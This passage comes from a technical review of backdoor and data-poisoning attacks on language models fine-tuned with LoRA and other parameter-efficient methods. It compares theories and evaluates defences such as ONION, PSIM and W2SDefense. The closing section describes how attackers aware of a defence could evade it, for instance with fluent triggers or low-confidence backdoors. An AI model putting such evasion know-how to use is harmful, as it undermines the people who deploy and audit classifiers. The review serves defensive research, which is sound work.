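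This argument holds only for the angle between the gradients. The paper's formulas use the inner product, which also depends on the gradients' lengths. LoRA usually makes the inner product smaller, so the formulas, taken literally, would imply that LoRA helps an attacker who wants it small and hinders one who wants it large.

A smaller kernel can also simply mean slower learning. On average, AᵀA is rv times the identity matrix, so for a typical pair of texts, LoRA multiplies the layer's contribution by about s²rv. With n = 1,024, a rank of 8 and s = 2, that is 4 × 8/3,072, or about 1%. This factor is the same for clean and triggered texts, so on average it acts like a lower learning rate, and any special protection against backdoors has to come from the small number of directions.

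The theory is hard to apply to real models because it assumes an infinitely wide network and analyzes a single layer, which is much simpler than adapting every layer of a pre-trained language model. The appendix extends the result to all layers and to the attention mechanism of language models, though the last line of the all-layer extension has the inequality reversed. Liang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuned language models behaved roughly as the constant kernel predicts.

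In their experiments, a higher rank made LoRA weaker against backdoors and stronger against wrong labels, as predicted. A smaller starting variance of A also helped against backdoors, as predicted, but hardly affected untargeted poisoning. They suggest that the kernel did change during training under untargeted poisoning.

### Triggers as redundant information

Zhao and colleagues explain LoRA's low ASR with the information bottleneck, a theory of how a model compresses its input. It describes learning as minimising

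I(X; Z) − βI(Z; Y)

X is the input text, Z is the model's internal representation of it, and Y is the label. I(X; Z) is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from the other, and β sets the weight of predicting the label relative to compression. A model that minimises this expression discards whatever doesn't help it predict the label.

In clean-label poisoning, the argument continues, the trigger looks irrelevant because the rest of the text already points to the correct label. A model that can change only a few parameters is then likely to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues express this as

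I(Z; Y) under PEFT ≤ I(Z; Y) under full fine-tuning

The paper calls the inequality a corollary but doesn't derive it, so it is an assumption that fits the results. The argument also needs a quantity that measures the trigger's effect alone, but I(Z; Y) covers everything the representation contains about the label, and LoRA was slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning on clean SST-2 text.

The trigger helps predict the label, so "irrelevant" isn't quite the right word for it either. Suppose half of the 6,920 SST-2 training examples have the target label and 1,000 of these contain the trigger. Knowing whether an example contains the trigger then provides about 0.16 bits of information about its label, out of 1 bit in total. This information is redundant, though, because the review's own words already indicate the label. With dirty labels, a poisoned review's words suggest the opposite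 of its assigned label, so the trigger is no longer redundant. This fits LoRA's higher ASR in that test.

However, redundancy can't explain the difference between the tuning methods. The trigger was just as redundant under full fine-tuning, and the fully fine-tuned model learned it almost perfectly. The argument therefore depends on LoRA's small number of trainable parameters to explain its low ASR.

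According to a second corollary, also given without a derivation, a poisoned teacher increases I(Z; Y) by passing on its internal representation of the trigger. The experiments support this only in part, because matching the teacher's internal representations raised ASR only when the model also matched its outputs. In this test on SST-2, ASR was 15.73% with ordinary training and 14.08% when the model matched only the internal representations. Matching only the outputs raised ASR to 72.28%, and matching both raised it to 94.94%.

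### Where the theories could be tested against each other

Most of these theories cover only one of the two situations.

| Theory | Poisoned base model, clean data | Clean base model, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Too few to overwrite the backdoor | Too few to learn the backdoor |
| Scaling threshold | The update is too weak to outweigh the backdoor | Not covered |
| Neural tangent kernel | Not covered | The update has too few directions in which to learn the trigger |
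| Information bottleneck | Not covered | The model discards a redundant trigger |

The threshold and kernel theories are compatible and may partly describe the same effect. If LoRA learns slowly, its update stays too small to override an existing backdoor or create a strong new one.

Researchers could separate the effects of parameter count and update strength by training LoRA on a poisoned base model at several ranks, then rescaling every update to the same largest singular value. If parameter count matters most, ASR should still fall as rank rises. If the threshold explains the results better, ASR should depend on the update's strength and direction, whatever its rank.

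Training LoRA for longer on poisoned data would help show whether it learns the backdoor slowly or discards the trigger as redundant (compression). Researchers could record how far the trigger moves the model's scores towards the target label, which would reveal a weak backdoor even when few predictions change. If LoRA is only slow, this shift should keep growing and the attack success rate should approach that of full fine-tuning. If the model is discarding the trigger, the shift should stay small or shrink.

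The information bottleneck theory gives a reason to expect a larger gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning with clean labels than with dirty ones. On SST-2, LoRA's attack success rate was 84 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning's with clean labels and 39 points lower with dirty labels. This difference fits the theory if the other settings were the same, but redundancy can't explain the 39-point gap with dirty labels. Repeating the dirty-label test at several ranks and learning rates would show whether that gap comes from too few update directions or from slow learning.

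## Experiments with defences

A user who suspects a backdoor can clean each text before classifying it, refuse texts that look triggered, or retrain the model. Each of these defences can lower the attack success rate (ASR), but a lower ASR may mean either that the model now classifies triggered texts correctly or only that it gives no answer for them.

### Cleaning the text

ONION, back-translation and SCPD all alter the input text and leave the classifier unchanged. ONION deletes each word in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how much the text's perplexity falls. If the fall is large, the word probably doesn't belong, and ONION removes it. Back-translation translates the text into German and back to try to remove the trigger. SCPD rewrites the text into a fixed sentence structure.

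Zhao and colleagues tested all three defences on their poisoned base models after clean fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates in percent for LoRA on SST-2 when the attacker had only substitute data, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Model and trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | SCPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 99.74 (95.71) | 18.81 (93.95) | 19.36 (93.02) | 38.17 (85.33) |
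| RoBERTa, InSent | 87.09 (95.68) | 78.43 (93.90) | 60.83 (93.79) | 26.84 (84.18) |
| RoBERTa, SynAttack | 71.10 (95.79) | 67.98 (93.90) | 58.63 (92.80) | 37.95 (83.96) |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 100 (95.94) | 21.45 (90.71) | 20.79 (91.98) | 40.37 (84.56) |
| LLaMA, InSent | 100 (96.10) | 93.83 (91.21) | 94.38 (93.68) | 27.72 (84.78) |
| LLaMA, SynAttack | 70.85 (95.61) | 69.30 (91.43) | 57.53 (92.42) | 44.33 (85.22) |

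ONION deletes words that make a text less fluent. It works against the rare word "mn", which is improbable almost anywhere, but hardly at all against the other triggers. "I watched this 3D movie", for example, is ordinary English, and deleting one of its words doesn't make the text more fluent. Back-translation has much the same weakness, presumably because a good translator keeps the meaning of a whole sentence.

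SCPD lowered the attack success rate for every trigger, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 12 points. A drop that raises the error rate from 4% to 15% makes the defended classifier a poor replacement for the original.

Back-translation does worse on CoLA, where the task is to judge grammar. It lowered the rare word's ASR to between 14% and 22% under LoRA, but clean accuracy fell to about 71%, close to the 69.1% that a classifier would score by labelling every sentence acceptable. The translation model produces mostly grammatical English, so it probably corrects the errors that the classifier is supposed to detect.

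Luong and Chen compare RoRA, their modified LoRA, with these three defences, but their figures for the defences are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues. The comparison is supposed to assume that the attacker had substitute data, yet the figures for LLaMA on SST-2 match the setting in which the attacker had the user's data. They therefore report an ASR of 53.79% for SCPD with the inserted sentence, instead of 27.72%.

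### How much of the remaining 20% is ordinary error

A defended model with an attack success rate of about 20% may still respond to the trigger in some texts, or it may be making ordinary classification errors. Testing an unpoisoned model on the same cleaned texts would give a baseline for those errors, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

The closest substitute is their fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had lost most of its rare-word backdoor before any defence was applied. Its ASR was 7.15% with ONION and 5.94% with back-translation. Ordinary errors therefore probably account for at most about 7 of the 19 percentage points that remained under LoRA, and the other 12 or so come from triggers that got through the defence.

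SCPD creates many errors of its own. With the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, it raised ASR from 13.75% to 18.37% for the rare word and from 9.35% to 20.57% for the inserted sentence. Under LoRA, ASR for the inserted sentence was 26.84% after SCPD, only about 6 points higher than with full fine-tuning, so most of it probably comes from errors caused by the rewriting.

If ONION damages triggered and clean reviews about equally, ordinary errors can explain only part of LLaMA's ASR with the rare word. With ONION applied, the ASR was 21.45%, or 195 of the 909 non-target reviews, and the model misclassified about 169 of the 1,821 clean reviews. If those mistakes were evenly divided between the classes, about 85 of the 195 successes would be ordinary errors. Even if every mistake fell in the non-target class, about 26 successes would remain unexplained.

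### Rejecting suspicious texts

Zhao and colleagues also propose their own defence, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM). It relies on the high confidence with which a backdoored model usually gives the target label. In an example from Luong and Chen, a LoRA-tuned model misclassified a favourable review with 97% confidence when it contained the rare word and 100% when it contained the inserted sentence. A model may be just as confident about an ordinary review, however, so PSIM first has to lower its confidence on clean text:

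1. The user takes the clean training examples and replaces their labels with random ones.
2. The user trains a second copy of the poisoned model on these examples, normally with P-tuning v1. This copy can't learn the task, so with two labels its confidence on clean text drifts towards 50%. The examples never contain the trigger, so its link to the target label should survive.
3. Each new text goes to this copy first. If the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the text.
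4. The ordinary classifier labels the texts that pass.

A threshold of 0.7 gave the best overall result of the five tested between 0.6 and 0.8. Zhao and colleagues write that very high thresholds reduced clean accuracy, which is odd because raising the threshold rejects fewer texts.

The next table shows ASR under LoRA on SST-2, without and then with PSIM, and the clean accuracy lost in percentage points.

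| Model and trigger | ASR, substitute data | Accuracy lost | ASR, user's data | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 99.70 → 7.92 | 1.98 | 98.35 → 1.79 | 1.92 |
| BERT, InSent | 100 → 17.82 | 6.15 | 99.23 → 38.17 | 1.43 |
| BERT, SynAttack | 79.32 → 33.03 | 5.44 | 98.38 → 23.13 | 1.50 |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 99.74 → 0 | 0.05 | 100 → 0.07 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 87.09 → 0.14 | 0.06 | 100 → 0.62 | 2.64 |
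| RoBERTa, SynAttack | 71.10 → 7.40 | 0.66 | 97.91 → 3.30 | 2.53 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 100 → 0 | 1.16 | 100 → 0 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA, InSent | 100 → 0 | 1.59 | 100 → 1.10 | 0 |
| LLaMA, SynAttack | 70.85 → 29.04 | 1.54 | 98.57 → 55.34 | 4.89 |

PSIM stopped nearly every attack on RoBERTa. On LLaMA, it stopped both inserted triggers but failed against the structural trigger. When the attacker had the user's data, 50.61% to 56.00% of structural-trigger attacks on LLaMA still succeeded, depending on how the user had tuned the classifier. When the attacker used substitute data, 54% to 61% succeeded on customer reviews.

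On SST-2, PSIM let through more than half the triggered reviews and also lowered clean accuracy by nearly 5 points. The copy's confidence on clean and triggered reviews must therefore overlap, so a different threshold would not easily fix the failure. A lower threshold would catch more triggered reviews but also reject more clean ones.

PSIM seems safe to add to a model that has no backdoor, since it lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned BERT by 0.1 to 1.1 points. It also worked on a BERT model with two triggers, reducing ASR under LoRA from 100% to 4.95%.

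The researchers say PSIM works because PEFT tends to preserve backdoors, but the second copy doesn't seem to need PEFT. With the rare-word trigger in BERT, training the copy by full fine-tuning lowered the LoRA classifier's ASR to 3.63%, compared with 7.92% for P-tuning v1 and 27.79% for P-tuning v2. Full fine-tuning also reduced accuracy by about 1.4 points more than P-tuning v1 did. It may work because training on random labels disturbs the backdoor less than training on real ones.

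### What ASR means when a system can refuse

If a classifier has two labels and rejects no texts, a triggered text that doesn't get the target label gets the correct one, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% means 92% accuracy on triggered texts. This doesn't hold for PSIM, because a text it rejects counts as a failed attack but gets no label.

Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to 500 negative reviews and the filter rejects 450 of them. Of the remaining 50, the classifier labels 40 positive and 10 negative. ASR is 40/500, or 8%, but the system has correctly labelled only 10 of the 500 reviews, or 2%. A filter that rejected every text would have an ASR of zero.

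Luong and Chen left PSIM out of their comparison because the texts it rejects never reach the classifier. They also object that it needs several rounds of training and doesn't improve the model. PSIM would have done better on their own summary score, clean accuracy minus ASR. For LLaMA with the rare-word trigger on SST-2, PSIM would score 94.78 and RoRA scores 91.43, although RoRA makes the model give the correct label and PSIM does not.

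Refusing to classify a suspicious input can still be the right response. If someone adds a trigger to spam, the filter's owner loses nothing by blocking the message. But a shop that sorts customer reviews would lose every honest review that resembled the trigger, or have to pay someone to read the rejected reviews.

A study of a defence that rejects texts should therefore report its detection rate (the share of triggered texts it rejects), its false rejection rate (the share of clean texts it rejects) and the accuracy of the whole system on triggered texts. Zhao and colleagues report none of these, but their results allow rough estimates of the first two.

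If ASR was 100% before the defence, the ASR after it is the share of triggered texts that PSIM missed. For LLaMA with the rare-word trigger on customer reviews and the user's data, ASR after the defence was 18.50% with all three PEFT methods, so PSIM detected 81.5% of triggered texts. For the structural trigger on SST-2, where ASR under LoRA started at 98.57%, PSIM detected only about 44%.

For BERT with the inserted sentence, PSIM lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 to 6.2 points with all five tuning methods. One would expect such similar losses if the same filter rejected the same reviews each time and the researchers counted each rejection as an error. In that case, PSIM rejected at least 6% of clean reviews, and probably a little more, because rejecting a review that the classifier would have mislabelled doesn't lower accuracy.

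### Retraining with a clean teacher

ASR is easier to interpret for a repaired model, because the model should give triggered texts their correct labels. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a repair method called W2SDefense. It reverses the poisoned-teacher attack, in which a small backdoored model helps LoRA learn a trigger.

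The defender first trains a small clean model, usually BERT, on clean examples by full fine-tuning. This teacher then guides the poisoned large model while LoRA trains it on the same examples. The training minimises

α × L_label + β × L_output + γ × L_hidden

L_label is the ordinary classification error, L_output measures how much the large model's predicted probabilities differ from the teacher's, and L_hidden is the squared distance between the two models' final internal representations. An extra layer in the teacher makes these representations the same length. The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms.

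The table gives ASR in percent, first after plain LoRA and then with the teacher.

| Dataset and trigger | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNet | 99.78 → 2.20 | 99.78 → 6.27 | 92.85 → 7.04 |
| SST-2, InSent | 99.89 → 9.79 | 90.21 → 10.01 | 83.06 → 10.89 |
| SST-2, SynAttack | 17.27 → 15.62 | 17.38 → 14.41 | 24.64 → 17.05 |
| CR, InSent | 99.79 → 17.88 | 82.33 → 10.60 | 100 → 4.99 |
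| AG News, BadNet | 83.60 → 7.07 | 98.00 → 9.33 | 98.53 → 6.80 |
| AG News, InSent | 90.67 → 8.67 | 91.60 → 32.80 | 99.47 → 8.40 |
| AG News, SynAttack | 94.80 → 37.60 | 95.20 → 46.80 | 77.60 → 16.40 |

For the rare-word trigger, the teacher reduced ASR to about the ordinary error rate. The SST-2 results for the structural trigger are almost no help in judging the defence, because ASR under plain LoRA was already no higher than Shen and colleagues' baseline for a clean BERT. On AG News, where that baseline was much lower, a substantial part of the backdoor's effect remained in LLaMA3 and Vicuna. The researchers suggest that unlearning is harder with several classes.

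Matching the teacher's internal representations accounted for most of the reduction in ASR. For the inserted-sentence trigger on SST-2, adding only this term to the ordinary training lowered LLaMA3's ASR from 99.89% to 5.39%, while adding only output matching lowered it to 84.27%. When the teacher was poisoned, however, matching its outputs contributed most to planting the backdoor. Imitating BERT's representations may require a larger update than learning labels that the model can already nearly predict. This would fit Luong and Chen's argument about weak updates, but the experiments don't measure update size.

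The method depends less on LoRA than on the teacher. In LLaMA3, ASR for the rare-word trigger fell from 100% to 0.11% with P-tuning, but only to 20.35% with prompt tuning. GPT-2 worked as well as BERT as the teacher. The researchers also report ASRs below 10% for Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B parameters, but the figures for the 7B model are identical to those for LLaMA3 elsewhere in the paper, so one set is probably a copying error.

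The defender needs the model's weights, clean training data and a small model known to be clean, which serves as the teacher. Luong and Chen say that requiring a clean teacher is often impractical. The researchers assume that a defender can download a clean BERT or GPT-2 from its official source. That seems reasonable, but the defender would then already have a trustworthy classifier for the task. In the PSIM experiments, an unpoisoned, fully fine-tuned BERT was 92.99% accurate on SST-2 and 94.02% on AG News. The repaired large models scored 94% to 97% on SST-2 but only 90% to 93% on AG News. The two studies may not have used the same AG News articles, but a defender should check whether the large model is worth repairing.

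Fine-mixing, which also needs a clean model, mixes the poisoned weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes the result. Zhao and colleagues tested it on Vicuna with the rare-word trigger on SST-2, where ASR fell to 6.49% with full fine-tuning and to 43.12% with LoRA. On MPT, ASR fell to 9.68% with LoRA but only to about 37% with prompt tuning. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 96%. Even after mixing, PEFT again usually left more of the backdoor in place than full fine-tuning did.

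### Low-rank training against poisoned data

The defences described so far assume that the base model is poisoned. ProAttack poisons the training data and uses an ordinary prompt as its trigger, so there is no strange word for ONION to detect. In *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) chose ONION and SCPD as the defences to test against it. The later version also covers back-translation and fine-pruning, and Help Net Security reports that none of the four stopped the attack consistently across datasets. According to NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), 97% to 100% of the attacks got past existing defences in one scenario and 21% to 85% in another.

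The researchers' own defence, training with LoRA at a low rank, also worked against the rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers. The user needs a base model without a backdoor and control over the training. The defence has an advantage over PSIM and W2SDefense because it requires no clean data.

The right rank is hard to choose. Shuai Zhao told Help Net Security that it depends on the task and that LoRA needs careful tuning for each one. A user who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure ASR, and clean accuracy does little to reveal a backdoor.

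The researchers designed the defence for clean-label attacks and say that its performance against dirty-label attacks needs further study. The OPT experiments suggest that it would be much weaker against dirty-label attacks, because they had a far higher ASR on LoRA.

Low-rank training is also the wrong choice if the base model is poisoned, because LoRA preserves a backdoor that full fine-tuning might weaken. The two sets of experiments therefore support opposite choices for a user who trusts neither the model nor the data.

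### Removing a backdoor from an adapter

Two defences from 2026 try to repair a downloaded LoRA adapter without retraining it on the user's task. No published results show how either works on a text classifier. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), one of the two, tests five attacks that make a chatbot produce harmful answers.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, compared a model's internal responses to texts with and without the trigger. They then removed from each part of the adapter the single direction that best separated the two sets of responses. This took less than five seconds and reduced ASR from 60.4% to 0% on standard benchmarks and from 70.3% to 0% on a separate set of 1,000 samples. Because a user doesn't normally know the trigger, they also tried harmless polite phrases in its place. These phrases produced nearly the same direction, and ASR again fell to 0%.

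Fu and Gao warn that such a fall in ASR doesn't mean the backdoor is gone from the weights. In a news classifier, Hong and Wang found that a backdoor suppressed by a clean LoRA module came back once they removed the module. RoRA is also designed to outweigh a backdoor in the frozen weights without deleting it. A user who swaps, merges or retrains the adapter should therefore measure ASR again.

### Attackers who know the defence

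An attacker who knows which defence a user relies on can choose a trigger or training method to get around it. The table shows what each defence requires and whether its developers tested it against such an attacker.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Informed attacker tested? |
|---|---|---|
| ONION, back-translation, SCPD | A language, translation or paraphrasing model | Not in the PEFT experiments |
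| PSIM | Model weights and clean training data | No |
| W2SDefense | Model weights, clean training data and a clean small model | No |
| Low-rank training | A clean base model and control over training | None mentioned by Help Net Security |
| RoRA | Model weights and clean training data | No, left to future work |
| PEFTGuard | Many adapters already labelled as clean or backdoored | Yes |

PEFTGuard, a detector for backdoored adapters, missed all of them after they were adjusted in one particular way. Testing a detector on adjusted adapters can therefore change the result considerably.

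The standard attacks suggest how the other defences would fare against an attacker who expects them. The inserted-sentence results show that a fluent trigger sentence is enough to evade ONION. PSIM depends on the model being unusually confident about triggered texts, and the structural trigger in LLaMA got past it more than half the time without any attempt to evade it. An attacker who deliberately kept the model's confidence low might do better.

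Low-rank training faces an even simpler response, since the attacker can poison more examples, which raised LoRA's ASR sharply in the OPT experiments.

W2SDefense and RoRA have the best results among the methods that repair the model, but neither has yet been tested in a comparable way against an attacker who knows the defence. Hong and Wang's attacker simulates the user's PEFT training while planting the backdoor, and could simulate either defence in the same way. A fair test would give this attacker the defence's code and a substitute dataset, keep the defender's settings fixed, and measure both ASR and accuracy on triggered texts over several training runs.
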